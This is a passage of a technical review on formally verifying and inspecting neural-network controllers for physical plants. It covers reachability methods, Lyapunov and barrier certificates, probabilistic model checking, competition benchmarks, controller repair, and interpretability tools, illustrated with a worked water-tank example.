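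Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe two ways to carry a set forward. Concrete reachability stores only a range for each variable after each step, so it discards any connection between the variables or between one step and the next. Symbolic reachability keeps linear bounds in terms of the starting state. On the tank it would combine two minutes into

h'' = 0.6(0.6h + 0.6) + 0.6 = 0.36h + 0.96

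which gives a range of 1.32 to 1.68 m from starting levels of 1 to 2 m, exactly right and with no splitting. It costs more, because the expression covers every copy of the network since the start. The team's tool, CLIPPER, therefore uses concrete reachability by default and turns to the symbolic kind at steps where a check fails.

CLIPPER can also split the set of states at any step, whereas ordinary network verifiers can only split the starting set. On two benchmarks, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of pieces.

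The shape used to store the sets also affects how much they overestimate the states the plant can reach. A box with sides parallel to the axes takes little computation, but if the plant's behaviour rotates a square set by 45 degrees, the box around it has twice the area, and repeated rotations inflate it further. Some tools use more flexible shapes, such as zonotopes (polytopes with central symmetry) or Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error range. Akinwande and colleagues think this difference in shapes is why an older tool, CORA, beats theirs on vehicles that change heading.

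### Errors in the sensor and in the plant model

The tank proof assumed a perfect sensor and a constant outflow. An engineer can replace both assumptions with ranges. Suppose the sensor may read up to b metres too low and the outflow may drop to q. At a true level of 2.0 m, the reading can be as low as 2.0 − b, and the network then commands an inflow of 0.4b. The level stays below the rim as long as

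0.4b ≤ q

The tank tolerates a sensor that reads up to 0.5 m low if the outflow is at its normal value of 0.2, and a completely blocked outlet if the sensor is accurate. It does not tolerate both faults together, because with no outflow any constant low reading eventually causes an overflow. Separate proofs for each fault would therefore not cover the combination.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, handle such errors by working backwards from the unsafe set. They treat the sensor error and outside disturbances as the moves of an opponent and ask from which states that opponent could force a failure. Let l(x) measure how far state x is from the unsafe set, with zero or less meaning failure. In discrete time, the worst margin over the next k steps is

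V_k(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V_{k−1}(x') over all next states x' that the errors and disturbances allow

States where V is positive are safe for that period. If the controller is a neural network, a network verifier computes the range of commands the network could give for all readings within the sensor error, and the calculation uses the worst command in that range.

This gives tighter answers than following sets forward, and it works with unsafe sets of any shape. But the usual solvers work on a grid of states, which grows quickly with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, the grid has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Lin and colleagues demonstrate the method on a taxiing aircraft and a rover.

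Small choices in the plant model can reverse the answer. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results from the annual competition for closed-loop tools, which includes a pendulum that a small network has to bring within a given range of angles. Three tools proved this claim for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds while the pendulum moves continuously. A fourth tool modelled the controller as responding continuously, and a simulation of that model violated the claim. The claim was also false when Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with a simple step-by-step approximation. The network was the same in all three versions, but the first is closest to how a digital controller works, so its result deserves the most weight.

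Industrial plants often lack reliable equations, so engineers may have to learn the plant model from data. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes a way to compute reachable sets when both the controller and the plant model are neural networks. Shen and Chou stress that the guarantees apply to the learned model, and they suggest adding a measured bound on the model's error to the sets. Because this bound comes from past data, it may fail when the plant enters a new operating regime.

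### Certificates instead of long simulations

A certificate is a function of the plant's state whose value changes in a known direction at every step. Checking one step therefore covers all future steps, so there is no need to follow the plant through time.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the plant settles at a target state x*. It has to satisfy

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else
V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*

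For the tank, V(h) = (h − 1.5)² works. Between 1 and 2 m, the closed loop gives h' − 1.5 = 0.6(h − 1.5), so

V(h') = 0.36 V(h)

and the squared distance from the target falls by 64% every minute. From the rim, the level comes within a centimetre of 1.5 m in eight minutes. The function also proves safety. Levels from 1 to 2 m are exactly those where V is at most 0.25, and since V never rises, a level that starts in this range stays there.

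A barrier function B proves only that the plant avoids the unsafe set. In a common form, B is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and B(g(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. For the tank, B(h) = h − 2 is enough. Between 1 and 2 m, B(h') = 0.6B(h) − 0.2, which can't be positive if B(h) is negative, and below 1 m the level rises by only 0.2 m, so it stays under 2 m. The level could oscillate forever below the rim and still meet these conditions, so a barrier function is not evidence of good control. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct actions during operation, but here they serve only as proofs.

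The hard part is finding the function. For the tank, a guess of V(h) = (h − 1.4)² would have failed the check at 1.4 m even though nothing was wrong with the controller, because V is zero there and positive at the next level, 1.44 m.

For systems with several variables, researchers train a second neural network to act as the certificate. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train the controller and the certificate together in three phases. The controller first learns to imitate a conventional one designed for a linear approximation of the plant. The certificate network then learns to fit that controller. In the last phase both networks change together, with a penalty of

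ReLU(V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ)

for each sampled state x, which is zero only where V falls by at least δ. Every ten rounds, the program searches for states where V rises and adds them to the training data. The team starts with joint training only in the third phase because it often fails from random weights.

Zero penalty on the samples proves nothing about the states between them, so a formal verifier then checks the whole region. It divides the state space into boxes and computes an upper bound on V(g(x)) − V(x) in each. It represents the networks exactly, with the on/off variables described earlier, and replaces the plant's equations with linear upper and lower bounds. If the bound on V(g(x)) − V(x) is negative in every box, V decreases everywhere in the region. Otherwise the program trains again with the counterexamples. Some of the certificate networks are positive away from the target by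 construction, so for those the verifier only has to check that V decreases.

Close to the target, the decrease in V becomes too small to check numerically. For the tank, V falls by less than a millionth at one millimetre from the target. Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, and the proof shows at best that the plant comes close to the target and stays there.

The plant might also jump out of the region that the verifier checked, even while V falls. Ledesma Martin and Pauli deal with this by finding c*, the lowest value of V among the outside states that the plant could reach from the region in one step. A run that starts in the region with V below c* can't reach any of those states, because V would have to rise. The states in the region with V below c* therefore form an invariant set, and every run that starts there moves towards the target.

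With a certificate, the computation needed for the proof does not depend on the length of the run, which suits plants that operate for months. But most studies in this area train the controller and the certificate together, on plants with known equations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test their method on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. A company that already has a trained policy can keep it fixed and train only the certificate, but a certificate of the chosen form may not exist for that policy.

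### Plants that behave randomly

The proofs so far treat every disturbance within a range as possible, however unlikely. When failures are rare but unavoidable, an engineer may prefer to know their probability.

Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks fully open about once in 10,000 minutes, and that in each following minute it has an even chance of coming free. From 1.5 m, one stuck minute raises the level to 1.7 m, a second to 1.9 m and a third to 2.1 m. These four levels and the probabilities of moving between them form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. If p_k(s) is the probability of an overflow within k minutes from state s, then

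p_k(s) = Σ P(s, s') p_{k−1}(s')

where P(s, s') is the probability of moving from s to s', the sum covers every possible next state s', and p is always 1 for an overflow. One sticking in four leads to an overflow. Over a day, the probability is about 3.5%, assuming that the level has returned to 1.5 m before the valve sticks again.

Probabilistic model checkers carry out this calculation for models with many more states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a tool that checks a trained network in two steps. The tool first combines the network's policy with a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every possible action. Because the policy picks one action in each state, the result is a Markov chain. The tool builds only the states that the plant can reach under this policy, which saves a great deal of memory. It then passes the chain to Storm, an established model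 checker.

Gross's example is a blood bank that orders platelets, which expire after about five days. The state consists of the day of the week, the orders on their way and the number of units of each age. A network trained by reinforcement learning chooses how much to order, and the penalty for shortages is five times the penalty for waste. Storm calculated a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps and a 1.1% probability of filling the store. Gross then replaced the policy's medium-large orders with smaller ones, without retraining, and repeated the calculation. Both probabilities barely changed.

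These figures are exact for the model, whereas simulation would only estimate them. They still describe what Bloor and colleagues call statistical safety, and they depend on the assumed pattern of demand. The method also needs a finite number of states. The blood bank suits it because blood stock comes in whole units. An engineer can divide a tank's level into steps, but each further variable multiplies the number of combinations.

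### How large a plant the tools can handle

The closed-loop competition shows how well general tools work on controllers trained by others. In 2026, it had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks include cars, aircraft, pendulums and a spacecraft, but no industrial process. The largest have 12 state variables, and none of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools took on some of the benchmarks.

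| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Simple vehicle reaching a target | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Quadrotor holding its height | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Same robot, training on sets | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
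| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no result | no proof |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a controller is to verify. CORA needed half a minute for the quadrotor, but nobody has verified the docking controller, which has four state variables and simple dynamics. Sasaki and colleagues blame its specification, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft. Simulated runs look safe, but the computed set of reachable states, they write, "explodes over time". JuliaReach can prove that the controller meets the specification if the maximum starting speed is halved.

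A safety proof often succeeds only when the starting set is split into smaller pieces. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 pieces and those of the robot with the ordinarily trained controller into 640. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain variables, so splitting works best when most of the starting state is known.

Verification also becomes harder as the number of control steps grows. A cart that balances a pole updates its command every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 steps in ten seconds. Only CORA verified this system, and only after the team had shrunk the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original size. In a process plant with one step a minute, 500 steps would cover a little over eight hours. Current tools can therefore verify about one shift of plant operation, but they can't verify a year without an invariant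 set or a certificate.

Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. The organisers report almost the same set of proofs as in 2025, though JuliaReach became up to three and a half times faster. CLIPPER, which was not in the competition, gives a better idea of what new methods add. On step-by-step versions of the benchmarks, it certified the car in 0.5 seconds, compared with 12 and 111 seconds for two earlier tools that encode network and plant as one mixed-integer problem. On the simple vehicle, it took 79 seconds, while those tools took more than one hour and more than four hours. CORA was faster still, at 13 seconds. None of these tools certified the step-by-step versions of the quadrotor or the docking benchmark.

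Reachable sets can be computed for much larger systems if the sets stay small. Shen and Chou computed them for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in all, over 100 steps, in 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. For a ten-joint robot arm with 40 variables, the computed range of the arm's tip was 75% wider than the simulated one in one direction, and splitting into 512 pieces reduced this to 53%. These runs covered only one or two seconds of motion. In longer runs of a single quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the computed sets grew without limit, and splitting reduced this to 24%.

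How engineers train the controller can matter more than the choice of tool. The two robot controllers in the table have the same size and task, but CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of states 180 times faster than the other. Shen and Chou apply the same idea by adding a penalty for wide reachable sets to the usual training score. Their networks had much tighter reachable sets and performed only slightly worse. A company that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

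It is unclear how well these results carry over to process plants. Many processes are slow and settle by themselves, as the tank does, which keeps the sets small. But a chemical unit may have dozens of state variables, long delays and reactions that nobody has modelled accurately, and the benchmarks include no such case.

### Why a safe controller can fail verification

As Kresse and colleagues note, Thomas Henzinger and others proved in 1995 that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems. A hybrid system combines quantities that change continuously with switches between modes, such as a tank whose heater turns on and off. Undecidable means that no program, however much it is improved, will finish with the correct answer for every such system.

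The reason is that these systems can simulate computers. Their continuous quantities can store numbers, and their mode switches can act as program steps. A system can therefore be built to enter its unsafe set exactly when a given program stops. A perfect reachability tool could then be used to determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

This limit is stronger than the NP-completeness of checking a network's outputs, because a solver always finishes that check if it has enough time. But the limit applies to exact answers for a whole class of systems over unlimited time. An individual system can be easy to check, as the tank is. Checking only a fixed period of operation can also make the problem finite. For the tank, an hour of operation amounts to 60 copies of a two-unit network joined by simple sums, and a solver can work through all the cases.

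Over-approximation gives valid proofs despite the limit because it allows a third answer, "unknown". It computes a set that contains every state the plant can reach, and possibly others. If this set doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the plant can't reach an unsafe state. An overlap gives only "unknown", because the plant may never reach the states in it, like the level of 2.2 m in the false alarm.

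When a proof fails, engineers can simulate runs from the suspicious states to look for a real violation. CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof, and if one breaks the specification, it recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds. This check showed that the competition's airplane controller is unsafe. If engineers find neither a proof nor a violation, they can split more finely, use a tighter method or a smaller starting set, or change the controller.

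### Repairing the controller

Retraining a controller alters its behaviour everywhere and may cause new failures. Blocking the last action before a violation is often too late. In the tank with the long pipe, the water that first pushes the level over the rim leaves the valve when the level is 1.2 m, so no command given at 2.0 m can stop it from reaching the tank.

ReachECO, Kresse and colleagues' repair procedure, uses the failed proof to find the earlier action. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and apply one fixed action in each. The team trains these controllers by ordinary gradient methods, but each trained controller is a digital circuit made of small lookup tables. The action in each cell is therefore known exactly, and the verifier has to over-approximate only the plant.

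The program follows boxes of states forward until one of them could become unsafe, either at the next control step or before it. It then tries other actions for that box. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for an action that leaves every possible next box with a safe action. If that fails, it goes back another step and plans one step further ahead. It records the states from which it has proved that a violation is unavoidable, so that it can rule out any action that leads to them.

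Repairs for different failures may need different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for one set of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original policy. The program then patches only the affected cells and repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step the change affects.

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of the procedure. First, any controller it certifies is safe for the stated period, or indefinitely if the analysis reached an invariant set. Second, the procedure always finishes. Third, if it searches every action and the solver does not time out, it finds a repair whenever there is one that its over-approximation can confirm. All three properties depend on the plant model, and the procedure may still return "unknown".

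The team tried it on three vehicle problems.

| Benchmark | Outcome | Time | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | five controllers, safe for ever | 19 s on average | 12.6% on average |
| Spacecraft docking | three controllers, safe until docked | 15 to 65 min | 0, 5 and 3,309 |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | one controller, passes verification | 42 s | 39 |

In the first problem, the program knew only that a collision was unsafe and could only replace actions with full braking. It covered about 96% of the states from which a collision is avoidable, up to a set distance. The repairs raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. When the team supplied the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, the repair time fell to two seconds and the share of changed cells to 8.2%. With the same information, retraining the same controllers on their failures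 took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the cells. A different retraining method without this information never reached complete safety, even in simulation.

The docking result goes beyond the competition's task, covering a larger starting region and more than 850 steps. But Kresse and colleagues trained their own controllers in the lookup-table form, so the competition's network remains unverified. One of their three controllers was unsafe before the repair, with only 76% of simulated runs free of violations. The repair changed 3,309 of its cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

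A failed proof can be hard to interpret, as the third problem shows. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. Some of the 39 cells that ReachECO changed lie where the simulated car almost never went. Those cells may contain rare failures that the simulations missed, or the over-approximation may have produced a false alarm. Accepting the patch makes sense in either case because it is so small.

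The main obstacle for an industrial plant is that the patches rely on cells with fixed actions, so a company with an ordinary neural network would first have to train a new controller that has them. The search also takes a lot of computation when the decisive action came many steps earlier, as in processes with long delays. In the car-following problem with a smaller starting region, the search took 163 seconds when the program kept no record of hopeless states and 29 seconds when it did. Kresse and colleagues say the most important remaining challenge is handling systems with more state variables.

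## Inspecting a trained policy, and what inspection cannot show

To prove something about a controller, an engineer must first state it precisely. An auditor examining an unfamiliar controller may have vaguer questions, such as which measurements it depends on, whether it treats identical pumps alike, and what it will do over the next hour. Researchers try to answer such questions by studying the inner workings of the trained network, and some of their methods also make a later proof easier.

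The tank's network is small enough to read directly. If an engineer cuts the connection between its two units, the inflow stays at 0.4 whatever the reading, and a tank at 1.5 m overflows in the third minute. The connection is therefore essential to safety. Nobody can read a large network directly, but engineers can still test it by cutting connections.

### Cutting connections and checking again

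*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) automates the experiment with a program called VERINTER, which takes a trained network, a model of its environment and a formula that states a safety requirement. Like COOL-MC on the blood bank, VERINTER builds a Markov chain and uses Storm to calculate the probability of meeting the requirement. It then prunes the network by setting chosen weights to zero and repeats the calculation. It builds a new chain each time because the pruned network may reach different states. The difference between the two probabilities is the exact effect of those weights on safety in the model of the environment.

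Pruning every connection from one input makes the policy act without that measurement. In a collision-avoidance task, removing one coordinate cut the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In a taxi task, the policy always finished two jobs even without one coordinate of the passenger's location. A stock-trading policy still never went bankrupt without the selling price, though it may have made less money, which the tested requirement did not cover.

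In a plant, results like these would suggest which sensors deserve a spare or more frequent calibration. But pruning an input has the same effect as feeding the network a constant zero, so the experiment reproduces only a sensor that is stuck at zero, not one that drifts. For the tank, a reading of zero means the tank is empty, so the network responds with full inflow.

Gross has also used COOL-MC to change a policy's inputs instead of its weights. The policy plans the upkeep of three bridges over 20 years. Each year it receives the condition of every bridge on a scale from 0 (failed) to 9, along with the year and the remaining budget. For each bridge it chooses no work, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement.

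| Input to the policy | Probability that a bridge fails within 20 years |
|---|---|
| True values | 3.55% |
| Bridge 1's condition rounded to three grades | 3.54% |
| Year always set within the last four years of the plan | 7.54% |

The last row shows that the policy learned to cut back on maintenance near the end of the 20-year plan, which the training score would never reveal. The reward covers only those 20 years, so late maintenance mostly prevents failures that the reward doesn't count. This matters to an owner who intends to keep the bridges for longer. The deterioration rates are partly invented, so the 3.55% is little guide to real bridges. The doubling is the more useful finding, since it comes from how the policy responds to the calendar.

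Gross also measured the output's sensitivity to each input by averaging the size of the gradient over all the states the policy can reach. The condition of bridge 1 scored 2.1, bridge 2 scored 1.3 and bridge 3 scored 0.9. Even when bridge 3 was in poor condition and the other two were good, its condition ranked only sixth among the seven inputs, which may mean that the policy neglects it. But an input can change the output a lot without mattering much for safety. For example, bridge 1's condition had the highest score of the three, yet it is the one that could be rounded to three grades with almost no effect on failures. A gradient ranking is therefore best used to decide what to re-verify.

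The methods sometimes agree on which input matters most. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), pruning one input reduced the patients' probability of survival more than pruning any other, and a separate importance test ranked the same input first in 93.4% of states.

### Mapping which neurons work together

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for neurons that act together. The model checker first supplies the states that are relevant to a safety requirement. The program feeds each of these states through the network, records the output of every neuron and computes, for each pair of neurons i and j,

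W_ij = Corr(A_i, A_j)

where A_i lists the outputs of neuron i over all the states. The neurons and their correlations form a co-activation graph. PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, gives a high score to neurons that correlate strongly with other high-scoring neurons. A second algorithm divides the graph into communities of neurons that correlate more with each other than with the rest.

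In the taxi task, 12 states were relevant to finishing one job and 206 to finishing two. The communities for the two requirements overlapped by about 97%, so largely the same parts of the network handle both. However, the important inputs for one job were the fuel level, the x-coordinate of the destination and the number of jobs done, while those for two jobs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. When Gross and Spieker pruned the top inputs for two jobs, the probability of finishing both fell from 1 to 0.25, the same as if the taxi picked one of the four possible destinations at random. Pruning the top inputs for one job reduced the probability of finishing it to zero.

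The auditor gets a shortlist of inputs and neurons to test for each requirement. The graph alone is weak evidence, since two neurons can correlate without either affecting the decision, and 12 states are very few for estimating a correlation. The pruning results are more convincing, but a matching test on low-ranked inputs would strengthen them, because a policy might fail after losing almost any two or three of its measurements.

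### Reading what a policy represents

Other researchers try to work out what a network's activations represent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent has no explicit model of the game, so it was unclear whether it planned ahead or only reacted.

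The team first guessed that a plan might include, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter and the direction in which it will next push a box away. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict these directions from the agent's activations at that square. A probe computes a score w_k · g for each possible answer k, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the answer. The decoded plans became more accurate when the team made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

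A probe might pick up information that the agent never uses. To rule this out, the team added w_k to the activations, which in effect wrote a different plan into the network. They built levels with a short and a long route, and tried to make the agent choose the long one. Intervening in the last layer worked in 98.8% of levels for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors. The box result was less clear in the first layer, where adding w_k worked in 56.2% of levels and adding random vectors worked in 31.5%.

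Probes like these could show an auditor where a controller is heading, but only if the auditor first guesses the right concepts to probe for. Bush and colleagues preferred probes to saliency maps, which mark the inputs that most influence a decision, because interpreting such maps can be subjective.

Sparse autoencoders reduce the guesswork. They rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

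x ≈ b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here b is a constant, the uᵢ are learned directions and most of the αᵢ are zero. Ideally, each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. As late as 2025, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* described interpretability work on robots as relatively scarce. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues have since applied sparse autoencoders to large policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 2026). Their program gives a feature a name from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next". The name counts only if it is correct at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, in runs not used to choose it.

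The team then forced features on, one at a time. In a policy called OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion features: the arm made the named movement in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In another policy, π0.5, forcing on the feature for movement in the +x direction had the opposite effect, cutting such movements from 36% of steps to 6%. The feature's name correctly described when it was active, but an engineer who used the name to predict the effect of forcing the feature on would have wrongly expected more +x movement.

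### Copying the policy into a decision tree

Instead of explaining the network, an engineer can copy its behaviour into something simpler, a process known as distillation. The usual choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements that ends in an action. A tree with three endings, or leaves, is enough for the tank:

| Reading (m) | Tree's inflow | Network's inflow |
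|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 1.25 to 1.75 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 1.75 to 2.0 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |

If the sensor is accurate, it is easy to prove that the tree never lets the tank overflow. The level rises to at most 1.45 m in the first row, stays the same in the second, and falls to at most 1.8 m in the third.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, the method against which later work compares itself. A tree that has learned only from the network's own runs can fail, because its small mistakes lead it into states that the network never visited. VIPER therefore works in rounds:

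1. Run the latest tree (in the first round, the network itself) and record the states it visits.
2. Look up the network's action in each of these states and add it to the data.
3. Resample the data so that states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to the resampled data.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in tests. The sampling weight in the third step is

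V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

where V(s) is the future reward expected from state s under the network's policy, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity if the first action is a. The weight is large where the worst action would be disastrous and close to zero where any action will do. This lets a small tree spend its questions on the decisions that matter.

The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed as well as the original networks on three tasks. One task was a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Because the tree and the game are both piecewise linear, Bastani and colleagues could use a solver to prove that the tree never loses in the closed loop. The solver also found a case in which the tree missed the ball, which they fixed by making the paddle slightly longer. They could not attempt the same proof for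 the real Atari game because they had no equations for it.

According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later method called MoËT follows the original policy more closely than VIPER does and earns more reward, and the solver Z3 can check the resulting policy. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that a very small tree can perform poorly if it imitates a complicated policy, and cites work in which searching directly for a good small tree gave much better results. The manufacturer Daikin Europe funded *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025).

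An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, use the tree itself as the controller for heating and cooling in a simulated building. They distil it from a planner that tries random action sequences on a learned model of the building. The planner can choose different set points in identical situations, so they run it repeatedly and train the tree on its most frequent choice. They then check the tree against two rules from heating practice. The set point must be above the room's temperature when the room is too cold, and below it when the room is too warm. Each leaf handles a known range of inputs, so a program can check the leaves one by one and replace any set point that breaks a rule with the middle of the comfort range.

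The program corrected 88 of the 1,646 leaves in the Tucson tree, all of which had failed to call for heat in a cold room. It found nothing to correct among the 599 leaves in the Pittsburgh tree. Compared with the building's default controller, the trees saved 150 kWh a month in Pittsburgh and 72 in Tucson, while the best earlier method saved 130 and 33. An auditor can trace every decision to a few comparisons and correct a bad one without retraining. The check may have a gap, because the algorithm as printed examines only leaves whose whole temperature range is outside the comfort range. If the comfort range starts at 20°C, a leaf for 19 to 21°C would go unchecked, although it also handles rooms that are too cold.

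### When a proof about the tree covers the network

The proof by An and colleagues applies to the running controller because the tree they verified is that controller. If a company verifies a tree but installs the original network, the proof doesn't cover the plant unless someone also proves that the network and the tree agree closely enough.

For the tank, the tree's safety proof carries over to the network because their inflows differ by less than the tree's safety margin at every reading. In the table above, the difference is never more than 0.1 for readings from 0 to 2 m. The next level is at most 1.8 m under the tree, so it is at most 1.9 m under the network, which is still below the rim.

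Agreement on a sample of cases is much weaker evidence. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the policies of five cooperating drones on a simulated grid. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test cases. A model checker put the probability of a collision under the trees at 0.3% per episode, well within the limit of 1%. If the tree and the network disagree with probability ε at each of H steps, then

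p(network) ≤ p(tree) + Hε

because the outcomes can differ only if there is at least one disagreement. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the last term is 4.2, which is useless as a limit on a probability. To keep the total below 1%, the two could disagree only about once in 29,000 decisions.

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and test the networks by simulation. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of 10,000 episodes, close to the figure for the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements between the networks and the trees happened near another drone, which helps explain why the collision rates are similar. The networks captured all the targets in time, a harder measure, in 48.2% of episodes, and the trees did so in 43.8%. The evidence about the networks' safety therefore comes from the simulation. The trees mainly help people understand the networks, though this takes some work because each tree has about 1,800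 decision nodes.

### What the weights do not contain

Even if these methods improved until an auditor could explain every weight in a network, some safety questions would remain open because their answers are not in the weights.

Inspecting a trained policy cannot show which outcomes are harmful. The tank network holds the level near 1.5 m, which is safe below a 2 m rim but dangerous in a tank with an electric heater that must stay covered to a depth of 1.6 m. The weights are identical in both cases. The user of each method has to supply that information. VERINTER requires a safety formula, An and colleagues took their rules from heating practice, and the important inputs in the taxi task changed with the requirement.

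Many reinforcement-learning methods produce estimates of future reward, like the Q-values that VIPER uses, so an auditor can look for states with very low estimates. But these estimates reflect what the designers penalised, which may not be what does harm. The bridge policy, for example, scored well for spending little in the final years. If the designers forgot to penalise an overflow, the overflow itself will not lower the estimates. An auditor can usefully compare the estimates with a written specification, but they can't replace it. Better tools cannot remove this limit, even in principle, and it applies equally to a PID controller.

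The weights also don't determine how the plant will respond. The Pong tree missed a ball with one paddle and never lost with a slightly longer one, although none of its decisions had changed. A faulty sensor can have a similar effect on the tank. If the sensor reads b metres too low, then y = h − b. The level comes to rest when the inflow equals the outflow of 0.2, so

0.4 − 0.4(y − 1) = 0.2

which gives y = 1.5 and therefore h = 1.5 + b. The same weights overflow the tank once b exceeds 0.5. With an offset of 0.6 m, it takes four minutes:

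| Minute | True level (m) | Reading (m) | Inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.10 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 1.26 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.41 | 0.23 |

A healthy tank that starts at 0.9 m produces identical readings, inflows and activations. No tool, however good, could distinguish the two tanks by examining the network or its logs, so this is also a limit in principle.

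Engineers can avoid much of the problem by verifying the closed loop over a range of sensor offsets instead of assuming a perfect sensor. For the tank, the closed-loop proof already covers a sensor that reads up to 0.5 m low, even if the offset changes from minute to minute. But the range has to come from calibration records or a second sensor, and the weights can't show whether the real sensor stays within it.

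The bridge study depends on a similar assumption, that the inspectors' ratings are correct, though Gross notes that trained inspectors can differ by several points on the same component. Rounding bridge 1's rating introduced errors of up to two points and did no harm. Inspectors who consistently rated every bridge too high could cause more trouble, because the policy might put off repairs on all three at once.

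### What inspection can miss

An explanation can also be incomplete without any sign that something is missing. Suppose the tank has two accurate level sensors, and the network uses the higher reading:

y = y₁ + ReLU(y₂ − y₁)

Pruning both inputs makes the tank overflow, but pruning either one alone changes nothing, so an auditor who tests them one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

Ahmed and colleagues found a related problem with their robots. Their program uses the named features to detect a failing run, and a language model then writes a short diagnosis. For π0.5, the detector scored 0.991, where 1 means it separates failed from successful runs perfectly and 0.5 is chance. Yet the diagnosis had the right type of failure in only a third of π0.5 cases and 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The record of active features lacked concepts for some stages of the task, so even an accurate summary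 of it could give the wrong cause. The explanations looked more reliable by other measures. For OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the language model's answers matched the record, and the main concept behind an alarm usually still ranked near the top when the team refitted the detector.

This is a limit of present tools, unlike a missing specification. The weights determine what the network computes, so a complete explanation exists. An engineer can prove an explanation complete by showing that it predicts the output for every input in a range. For large networks, auditors must rely on partial checks, such as pruning inputs in combination or forcing features on. These checks are improving. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study that classed at most one in ten features of robot policies as general, and their own method finds many features whose names remain accurate on an unseen task.

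Inspection may also miss deliberate tampering, but a proof that covers every input in a region is as valid for a tampered network as for any other.

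## Rules that correct unsafe actions from outside the policy

A safety filter sits between the policy and the plant. It checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces the action if it could lead to an unsafe state. The filter doesn't use the policy's weights. For the tank, it needs only the level, the height of the rim and a worst case for the outflow. With the outlet blocked, an inflow of u raises the level to h + u, so the next level stays at or below 2.0 m as long as

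u ≤ 2.0 − h

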